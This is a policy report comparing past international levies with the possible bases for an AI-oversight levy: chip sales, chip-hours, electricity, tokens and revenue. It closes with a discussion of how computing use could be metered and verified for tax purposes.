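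His critics in Congress objected to that independence. On 22 January, Senators Bob Dole and Jesse Helms introduced a bill to stop all American payments to the UN, including compulsory dues, if the UN tried to tax Americans. According to the Congressional Record (1996), Helms told the Senate that the UN was not a sovereign entity and that the United States should leave if the UN ever gained the power to tax people directly. The bill had 19 cosponsors, all Republicans, and did not advance, according to ProPublica's *Prohibition on United Nations Taxation Act of 1996*.

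Congress then put a milder version into a spending law. It barred voluntary contributions to the UN from the foreign aid budget if the UN taxed any American, and the president had to certify before each payment that the UN was not trying to do so. Congress renewed this ban every year through fiscal 2002, the last year the Congressional Research Service covered. In 1999 it also set conditions for paying off America's overdue UN dues. These were stricter in one respect, requiring that no UN agency had officially approved any effort even to promote a tax on Americans.

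Congress's auditors found in 1996 that the UN could not impose a tax without first amending its Charter. Amendments require ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States could have blocked one by itself. That year, the United States and 77 other countries said they would consider only voluntary funding.

Some members of Congress still want a broader law. Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill in November 2025, according to LegiPlex's *UNtaxed Act*. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the *UNtaxed Act*, the bill would bar UN bodies from imposing taxes or fees on Americans except under a Senate-approved treaty, and would stop American contributions from supporting a global carbon tax. Like the AI tax bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

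### The 1999 "bit tax" on emails

In July 1999 the *Human Development Report*, which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) commissions from outside experts, suggested a tax on data sent over the internet to help people in poor countries get online. Someone who sent 100 emails a day, each with a 10-kilobyte document attached, would pay one cent a day. Kate Raworth, one of the report's authors, said that such a tax would have raised $70 billion in 1996 (Dean, 1999, *UN Proposes Global Email Tax*).

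The rate and the revenue estimate are inconsistent. At one cent per 100 emails, raising $70 billion would take 700 trillion emails, or about 120,000 for every person alive in 1996. The estimate may have included telephone calls and other data, or assumed a much higher rate.

The UNDP disowned the idea within days. *UN Distances Itself from* (Winfield, 1999) quotes the agency's statement that it "neither advocates nor supports any so-called global tax". American officials and voters were already nervous about such taxes. That spring the US Postal Service had to deny a false rumour, spread by email, that Congress planned to charge five cents per message. Congress later barred the UN from using American money for any work on taxing the internet or currency trades.

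The bit tax failed before anyone had worked out how to collect it. No government formally proposed it. The UNDP had good reason to abandon it quickly, because the United States was then deciding whether to pay what it owed the UN.

### The European financial transaction tax

In September 2011, the European Commission proposed a tax that was similar to the Tobin tax but broader. It would have charged 0.1% on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. It would have exempted ordinary currency trades, which Tobin had wanted to tax. The Commission expected the tax to raise about €57 billion a year and wanted part of the money for the EU budget.

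EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state. Britain, home to Europe's largest financial centre, opposed the plan for a common tax on financial trades, as did Sweden. In 2013 eleven countries got permission to go ahead without the others, under a procedure called enhanced cooperation, but they could not agree on which trades to tax. Estonia left the group, and the remaining ten never passed a common tax. France, Italy and Spain instead tax some share purchases under their own laws. France used part of the revenue from its tax for development until 2025, as the history of Unitaid shows.

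### The charge on shipping emissions

The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, has come closer to a global tax than anyone else. In April 2025, its members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. If adopted, it would make shipping the first industry with both a worldwide fuel standard and a worldwide price on greenhouse gas emissions, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

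The framework would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, a measure of a ship's internal volume. These ships produce over 85% of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Each ship would calculate the greenhouse gases its fuel emitted per unit of energy and compare the result with two limits, which would both tighten between 2028 and 2035. Emissions between the two limits would initially cost $100 a tonne, and emissions above the looser limit would cost $380 a tonne. A ship with 1,000 tonnes of emissions between the limits and 500 tonnes above the looser one would owe $290,000.

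A new fund administered by the IMO would use the money to reward ships with low emissions and help poorer countries clean up their shipping. Island nations had wanted a flat levy on all emissions and saw this plan as a compromise.

The framework still needed formal adoption, so the IMO called a special session for October 2025. President Trump wrote that the United States "will NOT stand for this Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping", according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. His government threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the plan. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49.

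For much of 2026 the framework seemed likely to survive. It came through talks in September largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But another five days of negotiations in November ended without an agreed text. Several delegations now argued that the existing treaty on air pollution from ships didn't allow compulsory payments (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*).

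The IMO had reserved 4 December for the postponed vote but used the day to continue its ordinary meeting. At the end, delegates approved an outline for further talks that weakens the plan in two main ways. It replaces the two limits with a single limit that would later split in two, at a date and level nobody has set. It also adds an option proposed by a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, which would let a shipping company that missed its target invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund.

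Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that a company could then profit from missing its target, because it could keep the returns on these investments. A delegate added that companies would choose the most profitable projects, so small island states would benefit last. An international fund could spend the money where it was most needed, but under this option the fund might have little to spend.

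Talks resume in April 2027, and the rules cannot take effect before 2029. The original framework could technically still be adopted, but Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) describes this as increasingly unlikely. MarineLink's *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists* (2026) reports that the United States rejects any global carbon tax and has suggested a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas.

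Shipping companies disagree about the planned charge. Before the December meeting, 107 industry organisations asked governments for a workable global framework, because many companies fear having to follow different rules in different regions. But Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* reports that some Greek owners who had invested heavily in gas-powered ships sided with the opponents.

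### Digital services taxes and Pillar One

Tax treaties generally let a government tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence in the country. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. To get around this rule, some governments have passed digital services taxes, which charge large technology companies a percentage of their revenue from local users. Many also joined OECD talks on a deal known as Pillar One, which would let them tax a share of the largest companies' profits if they dropped their digital services taxes.

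More than 130 countries accepted the outline of Pillar One in 2021. The draft treaty needed ratification by at least 30 countries that were home to at least 60% of the companies it covered. So many of those companies were American that the United States had an effective veto. The plan has stalled, according to DT Next. A threshold like this protects countries from joining a treaty that misses most of the companies, but it also lets the country with the most to lose block the treaty.

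Digital services taxes need no treaty, and more than a dozen countries have them. The United States objects because nearly all the companies that pay are American. On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, even if it had a trade deal with the United States, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). It isn't clear that he could carry out the threat immediately, because the Supreme Court had struck down many of his tariffs in February and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days.

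Such threats have worked against some countries. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due. India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, while it was negotiating with Washington over trade. France, Italy and Austria kept their taxes despite threats during Trump's first term. Threats are most effective when a country is negotiating over trade worth far more than the tax.

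Kenya's 1.5% tax on foreign digital companies shows how little such taxes can raise. It brought in only $5 million in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch. The government replaced it that December with a tax at an effective rate of 3%, and the two taxes together raised $12 million in one fiscal year. Kenya struggles to collect money from companies based abroad, and even a modest American tariff could cost it more than the tax brings in.

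The European Union is considering a joint tax, which would be harder for the United States to defeat than separate national taxes. The Commission proposed one in 2018 but shelved it to wait for the OECD. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders, suggested reviving it to help pay for the EU's next long-term budget. The State Department quickly objected to the tax, which would apply to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million in Europe.

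France, Spain, Italy and Denmark support a proposed European tax on Big Tech, but Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Malta are reluctant, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. Any one of them could block the tax, because it would need unanimous agreement. Ireland has been the most outspoken, and its prime minister says the tax would hurt Europe's ability to compete.

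### The UN tax convention

Developing countries have meanwhile moved the argument to the United Nations, where they have a majority. In 2024, 125 countries voted for the plan for a tax convention, nine voted against and 46 abstained, according to Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026). The United States and Argentina voted against it, while European countries abstained. The American delegation has since walked out of the talks.

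The convention would set general principles for cooperation on tax. Negotiators are also drafting two protocols, or supplementary agreements, one on taxing services sold across borders and the other on settling disputes (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). African countries want governments to be able to tax a company where its customers pay for its services. The aim is to give national governments more power to tax multinational companies, and the UN would not get a tax of its own.

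The sixth of nine planned sessions of the UN tax negotiations opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to last until 10 December. According to taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*, the General Assembly is due to vote in September 2027, after three more sessions that year, and each country must then decide whether to ratify.

The text needs only a simple majority to be adopted, so the United States cannot block it. The economist Thomas Piketty argues in the Internazionale article that the convention will go ahead even if rich countries stay out. Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* is more cautious, because the UN cannot enforce the convention. Some experts fear that poorer countries will apply one set of rules and richer ones another, and that companies will refuse to pay under both. Companies may have a fair complaint if two governments tax the same income, but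 they could also use it to protect their current advantages.

### Which explanations fit?

The levies that governments have adopted help show which obstacles matter most.

| Scheme | Who receives the money | What the US government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spill levy | International funds | Stayed out of the treaty | In force since 1978 |
| Airline ticket levy | Governments, which pass on a share | Did not adopt it | In force in some countries since 2006 |
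| EU bank contributions | An EU fund | Had no part in it | Raised about €78 billion |
| UN taxes suggested in 1996 and 1999 | The UN or development projects | Restricted its payments to the UN | Never formally proposed |
| European financial transaction tax | National budgets and the EU | Had no vote | Never adopted |
| Shipping emissions charge | A fund run by the IMO | Threatened sanctions | Postponed until at least 2027 |
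| Digital services taxes | National governments | Threatened tariffs | In force in over a dozen countries, withdrawn in others |

Fear of losing sovereignty explains the American reaction in 1996, when Boutros-Ghali openly said he wanted the UN to have an income that governments did not control. It explains less about the American objection to digital services taxes, which each country passes for itself. Governments have also agreed by treaty to let the oil spill funds invoice companies directly.

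The European Union's unanimity rule for taxes made the financial transaction tax harder to pass than the bank levy. The EU treated the levy as financial regulation and passed it by majority vote, but the transaction tax needed every member state's consent. At the IMO, a two-thirds majority could have adopted the shipping charge. The United States had no veto there, so it had to persuade or frighten enough other governments to block the charge.

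Distrust of how the money would be spent has also contributed to these failures. Browne and Reintsma, in an earlier Congressional Research Service report, found that American lawmakers thought the UN managed its money inefficiently. A shipping industry source told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that companies doubted the IMO could manage worldwide flows of money. But the United States also opposes digital services taxes, whose proceeds go to ordinary national treasuries, and better accounting would probably not have changed that.

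The risk that taxpayers would move deterred countries from taxing currency trades on their own. Air passengers have to depart from an airport, so this risk is smaller for them, and governments managed to tax them. The shipping charge would apply to large ships around the world, so owners could not avoid it by registering their ships in another country, but it has still run into trouble.

The explanation that best fits the recent cases is that a powerful government expected its own industries to lose and could retaliate. American companies pay most digital services taxes, and the United States can threaten tariffs. The shipping charge would have hurt oil producers more than American shipowners, but the American government was again ready to retaliate, this time with sanctions, to protect an industry it favours. It had much less reason to object to the oil spill levy, because it stayed out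 of the treaty and the funds do not charge companies for oil received in American ports.

The size of a levy may matter as much as American opposition. The oil levy and France's original ticket tax were tiny, whereas the shipping charge could reach $380 a tonne and raise billions of dollars a year. It would have drawn powerful opponents even without a global fund. There are too few cases to separate the two effects.

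An AI levy would probably face the same opposition, because most of the companies paying it would be American and the US government has fought UN taxes, digital services taxes and the shipping charge. Governments could set up the agency outside the UN to avoid conditions like those Congress imposed in 1999, but the United States could still threaten tariffs or refuse to join, and other countries would then have to decide whether to go ahead without it. A vague levy base would give opponents another argument. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard even to say what counts as one token. A levy with a very low rate may have the best chance, since raising $100 million a year would cost American companies far less than the taxes the US government has fought. But developers might still oppose it strongly if they expected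 the inspections to cost them more than the levy.

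## Which should be charged: chips, computing time, tokens or revenue?

An AI levy could apply to chip sales, computing time, data-centre electricity, tokens or developers' revenue. To make these options easier to compare, each rate below is set to raise $500 million a year, which is a round number and not an estimate of what an oversight agency would need. The numbers of payers are rough guesses.

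| Levy base | Who would remit | Size of the base in a year | Rate that raises $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales (Nvidia only) | Chip designers, fewer than ten large ones | $107.6 billion × 4 = $430 billion | 0.12% |
| Chip-hours (hypothetical) | Cloud and data-centre operators, perhaps dozens | 10 million chips × 8,760 hours = 87.6 billion | 0.57 cents per chip-hour |
| Electricity (United States only) | Thousands of data centres, or the utilities that supply them | $1.76 billion ÷ 1 cent = 176 billion kilowatt-hours | 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour |
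| Tokens (hypothetical) | Companies that run models for customers, perhaps dozens | $135 billion ÷ $5 per million = 27 quadrillion | 1.9 cents per million tokens |
| Revenue (OpenAI and Anthropic only) | Frontier developers, perhaps ten | $70 billion + $65 billion = $135 billion | 0.37% |

The chip figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), which gives Nvidia's data-centre sales for the three months to 25 October. The electricity figure is calculated backwards from the revenue Representative Salinas expects her bill to raise. The revenue figures are less reliable because they come from unnamed sources and are unaudited "run rates", which project recent sales over a whole year. Axios reported OpenAI's in September, and Reuters reported Anthropic's for the end of July.

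Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. A levy of $500 million would be 0.07% of that.

There is no international levy on any of these bases. The taxes and bills discussed here are all American, and the money they raise would stay in the United States.

### Chip sales

Chips are the easiest base to count. The few companies that design the advanced ones already keep invoices and publish their sales every quarter.

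These records show whom to bill but not always where the chips go. In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) sorts revenue by the direct customer's headquarters and warns that the final customer may be in another country. It attributes $27 billion of its $96.2 billion in total revenue to customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many companies assemble servers for buyers elsewhere.

A levy on sales would also miss the chips that Google and others design for their own data centres. Governments could instead charge the manufacturers, since Google and Nvidia both rely on outside companies to make their chips. They would need to charge a fixed amount per chip, perhaps based on its computing power, because Google pays a factory much less for a chip than Nvidia charges a customer for a finished product.

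A levy on chips would also have to define an AI chip, which is difficult because the same processor can train a language model, render a film or forecast the weather. A performance threshold would exempt most gaming computers, but designers could sell chips just below it, as Nvidia has done to comply with American export limits. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is also an imperfect base because it includes networking equipment as well as processors.

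Chip sales can also change very quickly. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $41.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, $89.0 billion a year later and $107.6 billion in the quarter after that. If governments had set a levy in July 2026 to raise $500 million a year, it would have been raising money at a pace of $604 million a year by October. Sales could fall just as quickly if companies stopped building data centres. Companies would keep training and running models on existing chips, so the agency would still have work to do but much less money.

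### The American charge on chips for China

The closest real example of a levy on AI chips is an American charge on chips sold to China. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in return for 15% of the revenue, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. Nvidia's chip, the H20, was a weakened model made for the Chinese market.

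It was never clear that Nvidia had to pay. Fortune (2025) quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement". A formal rule might have failed in court because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The amount at stake was small, about $9 million, which is 15% of the roughly $60 million of H20 chips Nvidia sold under the licences it received that August.

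In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government got 25%. This time the administration used a tariff. Trump imposed it by proclamation on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) says it covers a narrow set of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States.

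The United States can charge an import tariff on chips bound for China because they pass through American customs on the way. Nvidia's H200 is made in Taiwan, and the company's export licences require an inspection in the United States before the chips go to the customer. The 25% tariff is due when they enter the country. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* notes that the tariff is less open to legal challenge than taking a cut of export sales. Peter Harrell, a former adviser to President Biden, called it "a legal mechanism to tax Nvidia sales to China", according to World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China*.

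The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups and consumer products, as Profit's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* (2026) reports. It therefore leaves out most of the chips that American AI developers use.

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of what the tariff could have raised. In the quarter to July 2026, its shipments to China of Hopper data-centre products, which include the H200, were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. The next quarter, it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A 25% tariff on that would be $600 million. The actual sum may be smaller, because the tariff applies to a chip's declared value on import, which can be lower than its final price. The $2.4 billion may also include Hopper products other than the H200,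 as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes.

On 17 November, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China but did not explain why. China had also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage its technology companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

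At a rate of 25%, the United States needed only $2 billion of taxable sales to raise $500 million, but a decision in Beijing or at Nvidia's headquarters could cut off the income. A levy of 0.12% on all of Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise the same amount without depending on one market. The American arrangement shows that a government can collect a charge on chips at a customs post or inspection point, using existing officials and procedures. An international levy could use similar checkpoints in the countries that joined.

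### Computing time

A charge on chip-hours would apply to chips as companies used them. It would raise money from chips bought before the levy began, and from companies such as Google that use chips they designed themselves. Cloud providers already record customers' usage to bill them. Companies that use their own chips also keep logs, but outsiders don't normally need to see them. An agency would have to verify both kinds of record.

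Computing time would be a steadier base for a levy than chip sales because operators usually keep expensive chips in use for years. But an hour on an old chip produces much less computing than an hour on a new one. If a company replaced its chips with half as many that were twice as fast, it would do the same work and owe half as much.

A charge per FLOP, or floating-point operation, would correct for this. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Regulators already use the total FLOP used to train a model to decide whether their rules cover it. Chips can do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so the levy would need a rule for converting between levels of precision.

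The charge for training a single model would be very small at the rate in the table. Senator Sanders's bill applies to companies whose models took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour, reaching that threshold would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. At 0.57 cents per chip-hour, the developer would owe about $40,000. For a model trained with 100 times as much computation, the developer would owe about $4 million.

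Compute levies have the same definition problem as chip levies, since a university could use taxed chips to study the climate. An exemption for small operators would protect most universities, but a cloud provider would still have to separate its customers' AI work from their other work or charge for both.

### Electricity

Utilities already meter data centres, so electricity use has the best existing records. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Virginia has an unusually large tax base because it has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres.

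A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would owe about $25 million under a levy of 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, the levy would raise its power bill by about 3.6%. Electricity is only part of what a data centre costs, so that figure is not directly comparable with 0.12% of chip sales. The levy might be unfair to companies in places where cooling chips takes more power.

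An electricity meter measures how much power a data centre uses, but not whether the power runs a language model, a video service or a bank's payment system. Salinas's bill would charge all of them if they used a data centre above one megawatt. Her approach makes sense for a tax meant to pay for the environmental costs of data centres, since a kilowatt-hour puts the same demand on the grid whatever it is used for. Charging a bank for AI inspections is harder to justify. Some AI developers could also escape a levy on utility bills by generating their own power on site, so governments would need to meter that power too.

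Governments could charge data centres for the electricity capacity they reserve instead of taxing the electricity they use. Ohio's utility regulator has adopted a comparable rule for ordinary power bills, which requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A levy on reserved capacity would bring in steadier income than a tax on use, but companies would pay for capacity they were not yet using.

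### Would a token charge hold its value better than a FLOP charge?

A levy on computation raises less money if developers need less computation to do the same work. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on training would also discourage the work that improves models.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for token taxes in *Position* with the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the computation, the model still replaces the same amount of paid work. The developer would then owe half as much under a FLOP tax but the same amount under a token tax. The researchers conclude that tokens are a steadier measure of the economic value that AI displaces.

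The example works if the levy is a fixed amount per token. But Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of what customers pay for tokens, so the tax also depends on the price. If competition forces the developer to pass on its savings, the price of the website will fall and so will the tax. This is a practical problem, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply since 2023.

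The three versions of the levy react differently to the same changes. Each starts by raising $500 million, and each row adds one change to the row above:

| What changes | Fixed charge per FLOP | Fixed charge per token | Percentage of token sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Computation per token halves | $250 million | $500 million | $500 million |
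| Price per token also halves | $250 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| Customers also buy four times as many tokens | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

A fixed charge per token protects the agency's income when prices fall, but it takes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, a levy of 1.9 cents is about 0.37% of the price. If the price fell to 50 cents, the levy would be 3.7%, and at 5 cents it would be 37%. Governments would have to keep lowering the rate or set different rates for cheap and expensive models.

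The number of tokens is not a fixed measure of useful work either. Some models produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer, so a developer could owe more because its model reasons at greater length. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tokens in the same sentence also varies between models and languages. A uniform charge could therefore make speakers of some languages pay more for the same answer. The researchers would set separate rates for different languages and model families, but the tax authority would then have many more rates to calculate and defend.

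They would also tax only final customers and exempt sales between businesses. That makes sense for a general consumption tax, which is meant to avoid taxing the same product at every stage. But the exemption would remove a large part of an oversight levy's base, because businesses buy so much AI.

For an oversight agency, the biggest weakness of a token charge may be that developers would owe nothing until customers used a model, whereas the agency would want to test the model before release. A FLOP charge would apply during training and would also cover models that a developer used only internally. Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP charge may be easier to audit and suggest that governments could combine the two.

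### Revenue and the problem of bundled AI

Companies already record their revenue, and auditors check it when the accounts are published. A revenue levy would not need a definition of a token and would apply to subscriptions as well as metered use. OpenAI and Anthropic together could supply the whole $500 million with 0.37% of their reported revenue. The 3% that Amodei suggested in 2025 would raise about $4 billion from the two companies.

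AI revenue is much harder to identify when a company sells many other things. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the monthly price from $30 to $33. The company could count only the extra $3 as AI revenue, while a tax inspector might argue for a higher figure because many customers would have cancelled without the assistant. If the company added the assistant without raising the price, it could report no AI revenue. Similarly, Google can use a model to improve search results and earn the money from advertisements.

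Representative Casar's bill uses two bases to try to close some of these gaps. While unemployment was 5% or less, a company would owe the higher of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its AI revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The revenue base includes certain transactions with affiliated companies, which would make it harder for a developer to sell its model cheaply to a sister company. TaxProf Blog reports that Casar told the New York Times that using two bases would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

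The token calculation would produce the higher bill only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. A company with $100 million in AI revenue and tokens worth $120 million would owe $3 million, or 3% of its revenue, because 2% of the token value is only $2.4 million. If its tokens were worth $200 million, it would owe $4 million instead. The token calculation could raise the bill for a company that gives away AI or hides its price in a bundle, but inspectors would have to decide what the free tokens were worth.

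Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap because their developer may earn nothing from them while other companies use them heavily. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, his bill would make the company that deploys such a model pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That test suits a jobs programme but would work poorly for an oversight levy, since a model that replaces no workers could still help someone carry out a cyber attack.

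A revenue levy also needs a rule against charging the same sale twice. If a legal software company pays a developer $60 for tokens and sells the resulting service for $100, taxing both companies' revenue would count the $60 twice and produce a base of $160. Charging only frontier developers or letting the software company deduct the $60 would avoid this.

A tax on profit would also avoid double charging, but it would raise nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic while they make losses. It would collect more from their suppliers, such as Nvidia, which recorded $11.8 billion in income tax expense in the quarter to July 2026. Other profitable technology companies have reduced their taxes substantially. Ramzanali cites estimates that Microsoft's effective federal tax rate is 2.4% and Amazon's is 1.4%, compared with the official rate of 21%. Companies could reduce a levy in the same way if it used the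 same definition of profit.

### Choosing a base for a fixed budget

Falling prices and better chips would matter less under a cost-apportioned levy, because the choice of base would mainly affect how much each company paid.

Suppose two companies each run a million equally powerful AI chips. One sells AI services and reports $20 billion in AI revenue. The other uses most of its AI inside a search engine and reports $5 billion. If they split a $500 million budget in proportion to AI revenue, the first pays $400 million and the second pays $100 million. If they split it by computing power, each pays $250 million.

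Computing power is probably a better measure than revenue for an oversight agency, because a model can be dangerous whether or not its developer earns money from it. The agency could avoid some of the difficulty of metering computing time by charging for each large operator's installed chips, adjusted for performance. Sales and import records would help it check the count. A company would owe the same for an idle chip as for a busy one, but that inaccuracy might be tolerable at a rate of roughly $50 a year per chip across 10 million chips.

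The charge would still cover some scientific computing and would miss small specialised systems. Some cloud providers that train no models would also have to pay, and they would want to recover the money from the developers who rent their chips. If operators refused to let inspectors count their chips, revenue would be a reasonable substitute, provided governments could agree in advance how to value AI inside other products.

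## Can cloud computing be metered accurately enough to tax?

Cloud providers already count the hours that customers rent their chips, and a tax could rely on that count because the providers bill from it. The operations those chips perform are harder to count, and nobody can yet reliably check a developer's token count without seeing inside its systems. Companies that run their own data centres have no rental bills to check, so inspectors would have to count or meter their chips. Most research on these methods concerns safety rules and treaties. The most detailed plan for checking a tax is a token audit designed for national governments.

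### What a cloud provider records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on interviews with six cloud companies, reports that providers record each customer's name, address and payment details, the type and number of chips it rents, and how long it keeps them. Providers know where the chips are because they run the data centers. They also track electricity use and network traffic to keep the machines working, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer might give a false name, but it can hardly alter the provider's record of the hours it used.

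Providers don't normally look at customers' code or data, so they can't see directly whether a thousand chips are training a language model or forecasting the weather, or which model a customer is running. They may also not know how precise the arithmetic is, which matters a great deal for a charge on FLOP.

Governments have started asking for some of these records. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use. A 2023 US executive order required owners of the largest computing clusters to report the clusters' locations, but the government rescinded it in January 2025.

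### Converting chip-hours into FLOP

To convert chip-hours into operations, an auditor has to know the chip's top speed and how much of that speed it achieved. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, put the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 of these chips for 30 days, or 720 hours. That makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, known as 40% utilisation, the total is:

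7.2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just over the threshold in Senator Sanders's bill. The EU's AI Act also uses training FLOP as a rough measure of a model's risk, and Irwin and colleagues note that the European Commission's research centre has explored how to measure and verify training FLOP.

Utilisation is hard to estimate. Forty percent is realistic for a well-run project, since Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38% to 43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). But Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia found that training on some of the company's own clusters averaged only about 20% over two weeks. Numerical precision can also change the total number of operations, because an H100 does twice as many a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

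The table shows how this would change the developer's bill. The chip-hour levy is 0.57 cents, the rate that raised $500 million in the earlier comparison, and the FLOP levy starts from the same bill.

| How the developer used 7.2 million chip-hours | Operations | Chip-hour levy | FLOP levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | $41,000 | $41,000 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 20% utilisation | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | $41,000 | $20,500 |
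| 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $41,000 | $82,000 |

A provider might not be able to tell the first row from the third. Nvidia's chips have a counter that shows how much of the time their main AI circuits are busy, but it gives the same reading whatever the precision. Developers also mix several precisions in one training run, so a FLOP levy would require knowing how much of the work they did in each. Even the rescinded American order had this problem, because it covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only 51,000 in 8-bit.

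Developers' own figures can be badly wrong even when nobody is cheating. One training job at Nvidia reported 54% utilisation, while the hardware counters showed 26%. The software's formula did not fit the model's design, so it overcounted the operations. Correcting it cut the reported figure to 18%. Under a FLOP levy, the mistake would have roughly tripled the bill. Tax law would also have to define an operation, because chips pad calculations to fit the hardware. In tests with large, well-aligned calculations, padding added 2% to 3% on average.

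With a chip-hour levy, an auditor needs only the number of chips, their type and the hours of use. Governments could set the rate for each type based on its published top speed.

### Companies that own their data centres

When a company rents chips, the provider and the customer both have a record of the hours. The provider wants payment for every hour, and the customer will object to paying for hours it did not use. If the provider reports fewer hours to the tax authority, its customers' invoices will show the discrepancy. But when Google trains a model on its own chips, only Google has a record.

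Inspectors could use Google's own usage logs, but they would have to trust the software that produced them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a data centre operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Inspectors could instead attach their own electricity meters, which would be harder to falsify but are poor at measuring FLOP.

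In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used Nvidia's A100, an older chip, to test whether power readings can limit how much computing an operator hides. The chip used about 13 times as much energy per operation for 32-bit arithmetic as for 8-bit arithmetic. The same amount of electricity can therefore power a little precise arithmetic or a lot of rough arithmetic. In their worst case, an operator declares work that takes up 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, and power readings cannot rule out hidden 8-bit work equal to another 116% of that capacity, which is possible because the chip runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. If the operator did that much hidden work, a FLOP levy would miss nearly three-quarters of the operations.

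That is a theoretical limit, and a real operator might not be able to hide so much, although the researchers did construct a schedule that hid at least 41% of capacity. They also calculated that inspectors could reduce the limit to about 6% with extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work themselves under the same conditions. A levy on chip-hours would only require a meter to show whether the machines were working or idle, which should be much easier because working machines draw considerably more power.

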